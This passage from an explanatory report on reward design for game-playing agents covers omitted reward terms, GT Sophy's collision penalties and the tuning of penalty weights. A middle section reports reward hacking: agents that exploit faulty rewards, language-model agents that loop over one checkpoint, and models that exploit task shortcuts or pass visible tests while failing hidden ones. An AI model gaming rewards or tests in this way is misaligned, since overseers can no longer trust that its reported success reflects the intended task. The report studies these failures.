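| 50, 50, 0, 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such an agent settles on a final state, every attribute left out of the reward is at its minimum. If any workers were still producing health, moving them to food would raise the written reward, so the agent would not have settled yet.

The loss depends on how low the neglected quantities can fall. In the city, health cannot fall below zero, so the designer loses about 6. Even with the incomplete reward, an agent that took over a city with all 100 workers on culture would raise the value from 10 to 14.1. But if neglect could cause epidemics and lower health to −30, the value would end at about −16.

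A second theorem shows that, in such cases, the person can end up below any given level of well-being if an omitted attribute can fall low enough and pushing the world far in any direction is either impossible or bad overall. The second condition tends to hold when extra units of an attribute become less valuable or take more resources to produce, as extra food does in the city.

The argument applies mainly to games whose goals compete. Goals often compete for time, because an agent that spends a step on one goal can't spend it on another. The boat in CoastRunners could not circle the lagoon and race at once. If lava lies across the shortest route to a goal, avoiding it takes extra steps, and an agent with no lava penalty will walk through it. But if the lava lies in a distant corner, the agent gains nothing by going there, and the designer can leave out the penalty at little risk.

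Some goals don't compete for resources. Electronic Arts' infantry soldier, for example, moved smoothly without being rewarded for it. The model doesn't cover such cases because it assumes that every attribute uses up shared resources. It also assumes that the agent eventually maximizes the written reward, which trained agents often fail to do. Designers can still use the argument to decide which omissions to worry about, by asking whether breaking each unwritten requirement would save something that the reward counts.

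### Whether more capable agents exploit omissions more

If maximising the wrong reward causes the harm, better agents might do more harm. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early systematic test of this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine faulty reward functions for four simulated tasks: traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game River Raid. They then trained agents on each function and measured the results with the intended reward. They varied the size of the neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, and in some tasks also the length of training, the precision of the actions or the quality of the observations.

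With five of the nine reward functions, larger networks got lower intended returns. In four of those cases, the behaviour changed abruptly at a certain network size. In one task, which was to control cars joining a motorway, the designer wanted short journeys but the reward measured average speed. Smaller networks let the cars merge, but larger ones stopped them on the slip road so that the more numerous cars on the motorway never had to slow down. This raised the average speed, but it also raised the average journey time because some cars never finished their journeys.

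Four of the nine functions included the right goals with the wrong weights, and only one of those four got worse with larger networks. The other five replaced a goal with a different measure, ignored one, or measured it in only part of the simulation, and four of those five got worse. The sample is small, but it suggests that omissions and poor substitutes did more damage here than poor weights.

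River Raid, the only game, did not fit the pattern. One reward encouraged the plane to survive while shooting as little as possible, whereas the intended objective was the game's score. Agents with larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points by passing checkpoints, although some agents exploited a bug that froze the plane at the start while the game carried on. Under another reward, which gave too little weight to smooth flying, larger networks did not reduce the intended return, but with longer training it rose at first and then fell.

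Recent studies have mostly tested language models, which already contain a good deal of information about the world before any reinforcement learning begins. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained models with 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, on a text version of a small boat race. The race rewards the agent for crossing arrows in the right direction, but the intended task is to complete laps. Models of every size learned to step back and forth over a single arrow. The two largest earned a written return of about 22 and an intended return near 0. A much larger reasoning model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, completed laps without any training on the task, earning a written return of 24 and an intended return of 48.

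The written returns of 22 and 24 are close, so this reward hardly distinguished stepping back and forth from racing. Unlike the CoastRunners score, it did not favour the loop. The trained models found the loop early and never tried a full lap. Making them larger, up to 14 billion parameters, did not help. The reasoning model evidently inferred from the picture that it should go round the track.

Other results are mixed. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found that in one programming environment, reward hacking appeared only in models above a certain size. *SpecBench* (2026) found the opposite trend on long programming tasks, where stronger models had a smaller gap between their scores on visible tests and on hidden tests of the same requirements, though even the strongest had some gap.

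How a model is trained may matter more than its size. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models, all since superseded, on office-like computing tasks that contained shortcuts. The models exploited shortcuts in 0% to 13.9% of runs. Two DeepSeek models shared the same design and initial training, but the one that then learned mainly from worked examples exploited shortcuts in 0.6% of runs, compared with 13.9% for the one that learned through reinforcement learning. Their later training differed in other ways too, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gap.

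A more capable language model is better at finding loopholes but also at working out what the person who set the task wanted, which may explain why the results conflict. An agent that learns a game from scratch has no description of the task to interpret, so greater capability only makes it better at finding loopholes. Pan and colleagues' experiments are closer to that situation, and the results from their one game were mixed. A larger network won't necessarily hack the reward, but a reward function that worked for a small network or a short training run needs retesting when either grows.

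### Fixing exploits one at a time

Flaws in a reward may matter less in games, because designers can watch the agent, fix whatever it exploits and train it again. Failures in a game do little harm and are often easy to see. For the Pokémon agent, the fix was to change one number. Fixing the environment can also work well. Thaman found that simple measures, such as removing access to files that gave away answers, cut exploits by 87.7% without lowering the success rate. However, models that rarely used exploits on the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions.

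Fixing one exploit may only lead to another. When the hiders in OpenAI's hide-and-seek game ran away endlessly behind a wall, the researchers enclosed the field and added a penalty for leaving it. The agents then developed strategies the researchers had hoped for, such as blocking doorways and using ramps to climb over walls. But the seekers also learned to ride on top of boxes, which the physics engine allowed by mistake, and the hiders learned to push ramps out through the walls.

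Fixes can also interfere with each other. Suppose each target in CoastRunners counted only once. Circling would stop earning points after the first loop, but the agent would still have no reason to cross the finish line. A penalty for every second would encourage it to hurry, but if a wreck ended the race, the agent might wreck the boat on purpose, like the platform-game agent that jumps into the pit.

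The designer also has to notice the exploit. In CoastRunners, the boat's finishing position would have revealed it at once. It therefore helps to keep some measurements out of the reward and use them only for checking. In SpecBench, strong and weak models alike did well on the visible tests, so the hidden tests provide this check. Automatic detection is less dependable. Pan and colleagues tried three detectors that compared a new policy with a trusted one, and each did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task.

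Each fix to the written reward may correct the ranking of one pair of policies, but Skalse and colleagues' theorem implies that other pairs stay in the wrong order until the written and intended rewards rank every policy identically. Even if the agents trained so far behave well in tests, those tests can't rule out one of the remaining failures in a longer run or on a new level.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a person is guaranteed to keep improving the outcome if they regularly rewrite the reward to include whatever currently adds the most value for the resources it uses. In the city game, this would mean adding health once it became scarce. The guarantee holds only if the agent wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for the person to react, and if the person keeps track of the attributes that the reward omits.

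*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, the best policy for a repaired reward does at least as well on the intended objective as a chosen reference policy. This rules out reward hacking as *Correlated Proxies* defines it, though the agent may still fall well short of what the designer wants.

These fixes are easiest when the designer can say exactly what went wrong, as with a boat that keeps circling. Unfair collisions in Gran Turismo are much harder to define.

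## Rules that cannot be written exactly: the Gran Turismo case

GT Sophy is a racing agent that Sony AI trained for the PlayStation game Gran Turismo Sport. It had to beat some of the world's best players while respecting the sportsmanship rules of motor racing. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes its reward function. Most of the terms use quantities the game measures, such as distance covered and time off the track. Collisions were the hard part because the agent had to avoid unfair contact, and nobody could give the programmers an exact definition of unfair.

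### What makes a rule soft

In serious races, human judges called stewards review each incident and decide whether a driver deserves a penalty. The game makes a penalized driver slow to 100 km/h in certain zones of the track until the penalty runs out. Stewards usually accept a small accidental touch, and they also consider the context, including how the contact affected the cars immediately afterward. Wurman and colleagues describe the written rules as ambiguous and the stewards' decisions as subjective.

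Sony AI's *Don't Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) calls rules of this kind "soft". By contrast, the game's off-course rule is measurable. The engine treats a car as off course when three or more of its tyres are out of bounds. A designer might dispute the number three, but not whether a particular car broke the rule. The game has no such test for fair contact because it records that cars touched but not who was to blame.

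Timing adds to the problem. GT Sophy acts ten times a second and receives a reward each time, whereas a steward can wait to see whether the other car spins and then watch the replay. The designers could in principle have delayed the penalty, but with their discount factor of γ = 0.9896, the agent mainly considers roughly the next 96 steps, or ten seconds. A penalty that arrived 30 seconds after the contact would count for about 4% of its full value.

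People also don't completely agree on what good racing looks like. Ma and colleagues asked ten people who knew Gran Turismo 7 to compare pairs of trained agents and choose the one that better met the goal of winning races while obeying the rules and showing good sportsmanship. Two people gave the same answer 78.5% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. They were judging speed as well as fairness, and they were not stewards, so this is only a rough guide to how often stewards would disagree about one collision. Still, if a reward function copied one person's judgement perfectly, another person would apparently disagree with it about a fifth of the time.

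### The terms for driving fast and passing

GT Sophy's reward is a weighted sum of eight terms, with weights that the designers tuned by hand for each of three tracks. Each track used seven of the eight. In the formulas below, a prime marks a value after the step, and no prime marks the value before it:

- ℓ is the car's position along the centre line of the track, in metres, and V is its speed in km/h.
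- o and w are the total time the car has spent off course and touching a wall.
- ρ<sub>j</sub> and θ<sub>j</sub> are the size of tyre j's slip and the angle of that slip.
- d<sub>i</sub> is how far opponent i is ahead along the centre line, which is negative if it is behind.
- c<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the agent is touching opponent i, a<sub>i</sub> is 1 if that opponent is ahead, and u<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the contact meets a written definition of a foul. Otherwise they are 0.
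- **v** and **v**<sub>i</sub> are the velocities of the agent and of opponent i.

| Term | Reward for one step | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | ℓ′ − ℓ | metres gained along the centre line, or zero while off course |
| Off course | −(o′ − o)V′<sup>2</sup>, or −(o′ − o)V′ at Sarthe | time off course, times speed squared (or speed) |
| Wall | −(w′ − w)V′<sup>2</sup> | time touching a wall, times speed squared |
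| Tyre slip (not at Sarthe) | −Σ<sub>j</sub> min(ρ<sub>j</sub>′, 1)θ<sub>j</sub>′ | slip times its angle, added over the four tyres |
| Passing | Σ<sub>i</sub> (d<sub>i</sub> − d<sub>i</sub>′) | metres gained on each nearby opponent |
| Any collision | −max<sub>i</sub> c<sub>i</sub>′ | −1 if the agent is touching any car |
| Rear-end | −Σ<sub>i</sub> c<sub>i</sub>′a<sub>i</sub>′‖**v**′ − **v**<sub>i</sub>′‖<sup>2</sup> | squared speed difference when hitting a car ahead |
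| Unsporting collision (only at Sarthe) | −max<sub>i</sub> u<sub>i</sub>′ | −1 if the contact counts as a foul |

The main term, progress, gives the agent a dense reward but also an incentive to cut corners. The program measures progress by finding the point on the centre line nearest to the car, so a car that drives straight across a bend appears to have covered the whole bend. The designers therefore gave no progress reward while the car was off course.

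A shortcut could still put the car ahead of its rivals, so the reward function includes a separate off-course penalty that rises with the square of speed. Before weighting, the penalty for a tenth of a second off course is 1,000 at 100 km/h and 9,000 at 300 km/h. The reward for progress in the same tenth of a second at 300 km/h is only about 8. At Sarthe, the fastest track, squaring the speed produced such large numbers that the designers used plain speed instead. They then doubled the penalty in two chicanes (tight sequences of bends) where cutting the corner was especially tempting.

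To test the off-course penalty, Wurman and colleagues trained agents without it to drive alone on another track, Maggiore. The share of laps that stayed within the limits fell from 98% to 90%. The average lap time rose from 114.47 to 115.07 seconds, so the penalty was helping the agents drive faster as well as legally.

The wall penalty helped the agent learn to keep clear of the barriers. It also closes a loophole, since a car can bounce off a wall to change direction quickly. *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (2024) describes this loophole for a later agent. The tyre-slip penalty was there only to make learning easier, because a sliding car is hard to control.

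With these four terms, an agent can earn a high return without trying to win. It gets nearly the full progress reward by following a fast opponent, while trying to pass risks a crash. The passing term makes overtaking worthwhile. If an opponent's lead shrinks from 10 metres to 8, the agent earns 2, and if the lead grows back to 10, the agent loses 2. The term counts only opponents between 40 metres ahead and 20 metres behind.

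If the term counted only gains, the agent could earn more reward by letting a rival through and overtaking again. Suppose the two cars trade places every five seconds, and each pass gains 10 metres for the car that makes it. Without losses, this cycle would be worth about 15.4 to the agent at γ = 0.9896, compared with 10 for passing once and staying ahead. With losses included, it is worth about 6.3. Wurman and colleagues say they made the term symmetric to remove this incentive and to encourage the agent to defend its position when someone tries to pass.

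The passing term closely resembles potential-based shaping, with the agent's lead over each opponent as the potential, but it leaves out the discount factor γ. It is therefore equivalent to proper shaping plus a small reward at every step for being ahead. This extra reward changes which policy is best. The designers intended this change because, with the progress reward alone, the best policy could be to follow an opponent instead of passing.

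### Contact without blame

The obvious way to discourage collisions is to subtract reward whenever the agent touches another car. Sony AI's researchers did this in their first tests against skilled players at Polyphony Digital, the studio that makes Gran Turismo. The agent was sometimes too cautious, braking and giving way when other cars approached, and human opponents could easily have learned to exploit this.

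One cause was that the agent was penalised for collisions whoever was at fault. If a rival drives into the agent, a steward may penalise the rival, but the agent still loses reward, and it can reduce that loss only by keeping away from other cars. To see how far the effect went, the researchers trained an agent with very large collision penalties. It pulled over to the side of the road, waited for the other cars to pass, and drove on alone.

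Under that reward, pulling over may well have been a good policy. Suppose racing in traffic earns 100 more than waiting for the traffic to clear, but carries a 5% chance of contact. Waiting is better once the penalty for contact exceeds 2,000. If the agent cuts the risk to 1% as it improves, that threshold rises to 10,000. The same penalty can therefore make an unskilled agent avoid traffic while a skilled one keeps racing, which mattered later in the project.

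The researchers next tried to penalise only the collisions that the agent caused. They considered training a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to identify which car was to blame, but they had too few labelled collisions. In Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026), the researcher Alisa Devlic recalls that the team had neither "precisely defined rules" nor "a dataset to learn from".

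The only remaining option was to write rules by hand, which the researchers based on the data they had and on conversations with stewards. They tried several versions, and in every one the agent found a way to hit opponents without losing reward. Wurman and colleagues report that as they tried to model blame more accurately, stewards and test drivers judged the resulting policies much too aggressive.

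The more accurate rule probably led to worse behaviour because a blame rule leaves some contact unpenalised. Suppose a rule matches the stewards' decisions on 95% of the collisions in a set of human races. The other 5% includes some contact that a steward would punish but the rule would not. If pushing a rival aside in one of these ways gains a place, training will make it more common, and the rule will match the stewards' decisions less and less often. A classifier with plenty of labels could have had the same weakness, since its labels would come from races that people had already driven.

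The problem became urgent just over a week before the first public race, in July 2021. In an internal test, the agents pushed opponents out of the way and blocked them aggressively when they tried to pass. Polyphony Digital's players said that stewards would throw such agents out of the event.

### A small penalty for every collision

In the final week, the researchers combined the two approaches. They penalised every collision a little, whoever caused it, and added larger penalties where the agent was more clearly at fault.

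The rear-end penalty covers one of the most common ways to make an opponent lose control. It applies only when the other car is ahead, and it grows with the square of the difference in velocity, so a hit with five times the speed difference is penalized 25 times as much. The penalty is therefore much larger for ramming than for a gentle nudge in a queue.

The researchers added the unsporting-collision penalty only at Sarthe, where high speeds made contact hard to avoid. Raising the penalty for any collision made the agent very timid there. The added penalty applies if the agent rear-ends or sideswipes a car on a straight, or if it is in a collision on a bend, unless the other car ran into it from behind.

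The rear-end and unsporting penalties both miss the case where the agent brakes hard on a straight so that the car behind runs into it. The rear-end penalty is zero because the opponent is behind, and the unsporting penalty is zero because the agent neither rear-ended nor sideswiped anyone. Only the penalty for any collision applies, because it covers every contact regardless of blame. Sony AI credits this penalty with preventing the agent from finding loopholes.

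The combined reward is still imprecise because it penalizes innocent contact, which makes the agent somewhat more careful. The designers accepted this error because leaving contact unpenalized would let the agent win by fouling. The extra caution was acceptable only while the blanket penalty stayed small.

Designers of later racing agents kept the combination. *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* (2025) uses a fixed penalty for any contact and another that grows with the square of the speed difference. The GT Sophy reward that Ma and colleagues used as their baseline in 2025 combines a constant penalty for any collision with a "complex penalty that tries to determine collision fault". In drone racing, *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a penalty proportional to impact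 speed, plus a constant 1 for any collision. None of these teams appears to have found an exact rule for blame that let them drop the fixed penalty.

### Removing penalties and changing opponents

Wurman and colleagues tested their choices with ablations, experiments that retrain the agent with one component removed or changed. Teams of four retrained agents raced four copies of the GT Sophy version that competed in October 2021, over ten seven-lap races at Sarthe. The researchers recorded the team's score and the number of "questionable collisions", a rough count of contacts that might have earned a penalty.

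In one version, the researchers removed only the penalty that applied to every collision and kept the more selective ones. In another, they removed all the collision penalties. The agents became more aggressive as penalties were removed, and stewards and test drivers judged both versions much too unsportsmanlike. The first version is more informative because it failed even though its reward still discouraged the clear fouls that the researchers had managed to define.

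Removing the passing term lowered the team's score in a similar test, which supports the designers' view that rewarding progress alone doesn't teach an agent to win.

The reward was not the only influence on etiquette, however. In another set of experiments, the researchers changed only the cars that the agent practised against:

| Training opponents | Result against the October GT Sophy |
|---|---|
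| Mix of the game's built-in drivers and well-behaved trained agents | best score and fewest questionable collisions |
| Built-in drivers only | middling score, many questionable collisions |
| Trained agents prone to causing accidents | uncompetitive, tended to avoid other cars |

Sony AI trained five agents from scratch for each row. The built-in drivers behaved too uniformly for the agent to learn how to handle anyone else. Against accident-prone opponents, the agent was likely to collide whatever it did, so it learned to stay away from other cars. The penalty for any collision probably contributed to this, because it applied even when others caused the accident. A designer who saw only the timid agent might have lowered the penalty, although the same penalty worked well with better opponents.

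Training GT Sophy only against copies of itself would not have solved the problem. A human going into a difficult corner may brake a fraction of a second earlier than GT Sophy would. An agent that has raced only its own copies has not trained for this, so it hits the car in front and gets a penalty. Wurman and colleagues point out that this cannot happen in chess or Go, where a player is never penalized for an opponent's weak move.

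The blanket penalty made the agent timid in the first tests but not in the final version. Sony AI attributes this change to better training opponents and the agent's greater skill at driving around other cars. Part of the improvement came from giving the agent more information about nearby cars. An early version received only distances to them along a fan of rays, which did not show directly whether a car ahead was slowing down. The final version received each nearby car's position, velocity and acceleration. An agent that can detect a rival braking can follow closely at less risk, so the same penalty is less likely to make it hang back.

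### A loss and a win

Four copies of GT Sophy raced four of the best human players on 2 July 2021 and again on 21 October. Each event had three races, with ten points for first place down to one for eighth, and double points for the race at Sarthe. The humans won 86 to 70 in July. GT Sophy won the rematch 104 to 52 and took the top two places in every race.

In July, the stewards gave the agents two penalties for collisions and one warning, and the humans one penalty. In October, at Sarthe alone, they gave the agents two penalties for excessive contact, and the humans one penalty and two warnings. In both events, GT Sophy was penalised about as often as its opponents, or slightly more. There were too few incidents for a strong comparison, but nothing suggests that the agents won in October because they had learned to race more fairly or because they fouled more.

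Changes to the reward do not explain much of the improvement either. The three collision penalties were already in place in July, and Wurman and colleagues report only small changes to the rewards between the events. Sony AI's *The Race to Turn a World-class AI into a World Champion* (2022) attributes the July defeat to problems outside the reward.

Each GT Sophy agent had two policies, one for driving alone and one for traffic. One car spun off at Sarthe because it switched to the traffic policy in the middle of a turn, at a speed that policy could not handle. Sony AI replaced the two policies with a single policy and a deeper neural network.

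The agents also drove too slowly when a rival was far enough ahead to pose no danger. Their training had included very few situations with a car 30 to 75 metres in front, and they reacted to the mere presence of a car ahead. The researchers removed the inputs that signalled a car's presence ahead and added practice at catching up.

On the last lap, one GT Sophy car overtook Tomoaki Yamanaka and then braked as he came past again. The researchers found that the agents' training opponents had never been able to catch up once they fell behind, so GT Sophy had hardly any experience of being overtaken. The braking looked just like the caution that large collision penalties had caused in the early tests, but reducing the penalty might have hidden the symptom, at the risk of bringing back the fouls. The team instead built stronger opponents and added a test for timid braking.

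The change of reward in the last week before the July event deserves part of the credit for turning agents that stewards would have disqualified into agents that could take part. In that same week, the researchers also adjusted other training settings and ran rigorous tests to select the best of a new batch of agents. Better practice, better inputs and a better network then made the agents fast enough to win.

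### Choosing the final driver

An agent's behaviour keeps changing slightly as training continues, even after its average performance levels off. One saved policy may be better at passing on a straight, while the next is better in a chicane. By October, the researchers had thousands of saved policies, and they did not simply race the one with the highest return.

A program first selected policies that balanced lap time well against time spent off course or in collisions. These went through a set of driving tests, including race starts and passing on straights. A committee then studied the rankings, plots and videos and picked a small group that seemed the most competitive and best behaved. After a tournament among these, the committee chose the candidates most likely to beat the humans with few penalties. Test drivers at Polyphony Digital then raced against those candidates, and the drivers'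 opinions counted in the decision.

People's sense of fair racing had its most direct influence here, when they chose which of the trained policies raced acceptably. They could reject a policy that drove unpleasantly without explaining why in code. The reward could not use their judgement directly, because people cannot score ten actions a second through more than a week of training. The reward function was still needed to produce candidates worth choosing from.

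The start at Sarthe shows the limits of both methods. Eight cars accelerate from a standstill into a chicane, and some bumping was inevitable among human drivers. The researchers tried many versions of the reward before they found a policy that started in a way the test drivers accepted without giving up too many places. They used it for the first 2,100 metres of the October race, then switched to a slightly more competitive one. Even so, the GT Sophy car that started in front collided with a human driver in the first chicane, slid off the track and fell to last place, though it went on to win. In a friendly rematch straight afterwards, the agents used the more careful starting policy for the whole distance and did about as well.

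### Replacing a soft rule with an exact one

Designers can also change a soft rule so that software can apply it. *Strategizing at Speed* (2026) describes drone-racing rules for an automatic referee. The referee determines which drone counts as the attacker, notifies both competitors, and disqualifies rule-breakers using only positions and velocities.

*Regulation-Aware Game-Theoretic Motion Planning for Autonomous Racing* (2025) does something similar for overtaking between two cars. The attacker gains the right of way once it is within a set distance of the defender and far enough to one side. From then on, the defender must leave it room on that side, provided there was room when the attacker gained the right of way. The attacker is responsible for avoiding a collision throughout. A program can check all of these rules, though the paper describes them as a simplified abstraction.

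Exact rules like these suit a competition whose organisers can impose them on every entrant. They would not have helped GT Sophy much, because the stewards at its races would still have applied their own rules and could have penalised an agent that followed the exact ones perfectly whenever the two sets of rules disagreed. Someone must also choose the distances in the exact rules, and a driver could try to exploit them by moving into position just in time to gain the right of way.

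Researchers face the same choice when they measure sportsmanship. Ma and colleagues used time in contact with other cars and time off the track as stand-ins for it when they evaluated agents trained on rewards written by language models. They moved an agent to last place if either figure exceeded the highest among five GT Sophy agents. The test is consistent, but contact time is the same for the car that causes a collision and the car that is hit. They note that human experts usually judge the agents that go into the released game.

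In *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay*, Capobianco, van Seijen and colleagues (2026) leave part of the decision until after training. Their agent loses reward for entering a zone around each opponent. During training, the zone varies from 0 to 2 metres lengthwise and from 0 to 1 metre sideways, and the policy receives the zone's current size as an input. Someone can later enlarge the zone for a more cautious driver or shrink it for a more aggressive one without retraining the agent. The agent still has no definition of fair contact, but a person who cannot write one may be able to watch a few races and tell that the cars are getting too close.

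How aggressively an agent drives also depends on the weights of the existing terms. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) changed only the overtaking and collision weights in a Gran Turismo 7 reward, both 0.5 by default. Using weights learned from comparisons of recorded races, they trained an aggressive agent with 2.7 for overtaking and almost 0 for collisions, and a timid agent with 0 for overtaking and 2.4 for collisions. They then raced the agents from last place against 19 of the game's built-in drivers.

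The aggressive agents collided and left the track significantly more often than the default, but did not finish significantly higher. The timid agents had fewer collisions and finished lower. The reward terms were defined the same way for all the agents, so even a designer who had defined fair contact exactly would still have had to decide how heavily to penalize a foul.

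## Why penalty weights get harder to set as constraints are added

A penalty weight is the amount subtracted from the reward for each violation of a constraint. The designer has to choose a weight for each constraint, and the right value for one weight depends on the others, even if the program detects every violation correctly.

### A workable range that moves

Suppose a soldier has to cross a map to a goal. It may spend at most 1% of its steps in lava, and it must look at a marker for at least 90% of them. Lava lies across the direct route. A detour avoids nearly all of it, but the soldier then has to keep turning to see the marker, which slows it down. These are the behaviours the agent might learn, without discounting:

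| Behaviour | Main reward | Steps in lava | Steps looking away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight through the lava | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Detour, turning to look | 8 | 1 | 10 |
| Detour, without turning | 9 | 1 | 40 |
| Standing still, facing the marker | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The detour takes about 100 steps, so the soldier just meets both limits if it turns to look.

If only the lava mattered, the designer would need one weight, L. The direct route would earn 10 − 5L, the quicker detour 9 − L, and standing still 0. The agent takes the detour if L is between 0.25 and 9. If L is lower, it walks through the lava. It stands still if L is higher, because the penalty for the one unavoidable step in lava exceeds the 9 points the detour would otherwise earn. The range is wide enough that a designer could probably find a working weight by guessing.

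Now add a weight M for each step spent looking away. The wanted behaviour earns 8 − L − 10M. It beats the detour without turning if M is above about 0.03, the direct route if L is above 0.5 + 2.5M, and standing still if L is below 8 − 10M. The range for L therefore depends on M:

| Weight for looking away (M) | Workable weights for lava (L) |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | none, because the agent doesn't bother to look |
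| 0.1 | 0.75 to 7 |
| 0.3 | 1.25 to 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.75 to 3 |
| 0.6 or more | none |

A higher M reduces the total reward for the detour. Keeping the soldier off the direct route then takes a larger lava penalty, but a smaller one is enough to make it give up. Suppose the designer sets L = 5 and M = 0.1, and later raises M to 0.5 to make the soldier look at the marker more reliably. The soldier now stands still, although each value works in another pairing: L = 5 with M = 0.1, and M = 0.5 with L = 2.

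In general, let R(π) be the expected main return of a policy π, and C<sub>k</sub>(π) the number of times it is expected to violate constraint *k*, which has the weight w<sub>k</sub>. The wanted policy π\* is the best one only if, for every other policy π,

R(π\*) − Σ<sub>k</sub> w<sub>k</sub>C<sub>k</sub>(π\*) > R(π) − Σ<sub>k</sub> w<sub>k</sub>C<sub>k</sub>(π).

The weights must make the intended policy score higher than every alternative, so each alternative rules out some combinations of weights. A new constraint adds another weight to choose and changes the total scores in comparisons the designer had already settled. It also disqualifies behaviour that used to be acceptable, such as the detour without turning.

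Penalty weights are hard to set when constraints compete with the task and even good behaviour sometimes violates them. If the desired policy never breaks a rule, a large penalty for breaking it doesn't reduce that policy's return, although it can still discourage an agent that is learning. The number of terms alone doesn't make weights hard to set. OpenAI Five's reward had more than 20 terms, and its designers changed them little, probably because most of the terms rewarded things that help a team win.

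### The Ubisoft and Mila grid search

Roy and colleagues used their navigation game to measure how quickly workable weights become rare. The agent moves around a small arena and earns 1 for reaching a goal tile, plus a small shaping reward for getting closer. It controls its velocity and the direction it faces, and it can jump or recharge its energy. The full reward for a step is

R′ = R − w<sub>look</sub>·(not looking) − w<sub>lava</sub>·(in lava) − w<sub>energy</sub>·(no energy),

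where each bracket is 1 if the agent is in that condition and 0 otherwise. The agent must comply 90% of the time for the marker and 99% for lava and energy. A policy that meets every constraint is called feasible. A policy can be feasible and useless, like the soldier that stands still, so the researchers also checked how well each agent reached the goal.

They tried every combination of seven values for each weight, ranging from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward. For each combination, they trained an agent for 3 million steps and tested it over 1,000 episodes.

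| Constraints | Training runs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Looking | 7 | all feasible, and many also navigated well |
| Looking and lava | 49 | 2 feasible policies that navigated well |
| Looking, lava and energy | 343 | no feasible policy that reliably reached the goal |

With one constraint, weights from 0.1 to 2 gave good results, so the designer had a twentyfold range to choose from. With two constraints, the successful pairs of weights were 0.10 with 2.0 and 0.25 with 1.0. The grid also included 0.10 with 1.0 and 0.25 with 2.0, which both failed. As in the soldier example, whether a weight worked depended on the other weight.

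The steep decline may not be due only to the number of constraints. Avoiding lava interferes with walking much more than looking at a marker does. Roy and colleagues did not report a grid search with lava alone, so part of the drop from the first row to the second may come from adding a harder constraint. They also trained only one agent per combination, so some of the results may be due to chance.

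Untested weights might still have worked in the last row. Neighbouring values on the grid are about a factor of two apart on average, so a working range as narrow as 1.75 to 3 can fall between two of them. The grid may also have started too high. The team used a discount factor of 0.9 in this arena, so a goal 20 steps away is worth only about 0.12 to the agent, hardly more than the smallest penalty for one bad step. A method that adjusts the weights during training later met five constraints at once, so the task was possible, although that method trained for 10 million steps.

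These results come from one small environment and one learning algorithm, SAC, so the exact proportions may not carry over to a commercial game. But in any environment, the number of training runs an exhaustive search needs grows exponentially with the number of constraints. With seven values per weight, four constraints require 2,401 runs and five require 16,807. At 3 million steps per run, five constraints take about 50 billion steps. Roy acknowledges in the later thesis that expert knowledge or a better search method can partly reduce this work.

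### Rewards fitted to one algorithm

The right reward values also depend on the learning algorithm. To study this in Hungry Thirsty, Booth and colleagues gave each of the four rewards for hunger and thirst one of nine values between −1 and 1. They discarded the combinations that obviously favoured the wrong policy, which left 5,196 reward functions. They trained ten agents on each with Q-learning, a simple algorithm that estimates the return from every action in every state, and ranked the reward functions by how many steps the agents spent fed during training. They then changed one setting and ranked the reward functions again.

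| Settings compared | Correlation between the two rankings |
|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor 0.8 and 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 0.11 |

A correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings were identical, and 0 that they were unrelated. At 0.07, a reward function that beats another with the first setting has only about a 54% chance of beating it with the second. Changing the algorithm had a similar effect on the 107 reward functions that participants wrote. The highest correlation was 0.25, between PPO and A2C, and several were slightly negative.

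These figures probably exaggerate the problem for a designer who cares only about the finished agent. The score covers all of training, so a reward function that agents learn from slowly ranks low even if they end up playing well. Some of the 5,196 functions still favour the wrong policy, and which ones do can change with the discount factor.

Booth and colleagues had their 30 participants choose an algorithm and its settings along with the reward. They also checked whether participants had overfit their reward functions, that is, tuned them to suit one learning setup at the expense of others. Of the 22 participants who tried several reward functions and submitted one that was correct at least on the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had earlier tried one that did better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. The threshold for "better" was a fairly low 20,000 extra fed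 steps over 5,000 episodes, or four per episode.

Some of the differences were far larger. One participant tried the rewards −0.1, 0.1, −0.1 and 1, and DDQN agents trained on them were fed for about 28 steps per episode. The participant then submitted −5, 15, 5 and 100, and agents trained with the same algorithm were fed for about one step in every five episodes. Nearly all the participants (97%) added rewards to guide the agent, even though every available algorithm could learn from just the reward for being fed.

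*Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape* (Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues, 2024) reports the same dependence in LunarLander, which, unlike Hungry Thirsty, has penalty weights in the usual sense. In LunarLander, an agent lands a probe on a platform. It earns reward for approaching the platform and loses reward for moving too fast or tilting. The researchers paired one reward weight with one setting of the PPO algorithm at a time, tried 100 values of each, and trained ten agents for every combination.

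The range of weights that led to successful training shifted with the algorithm's settings, and in some cases a small change in a weight turned success into failure. The weight for distance to the platform depended strongly on the settings, while the weight for tilting hardly did. The best tilting weight was usually near zero, so a designer could have dropped that term.

A studio's penalty weights may therefore stop working when a programmer changes the learning rate or switches to a newer algorithm.

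### Letting a program search

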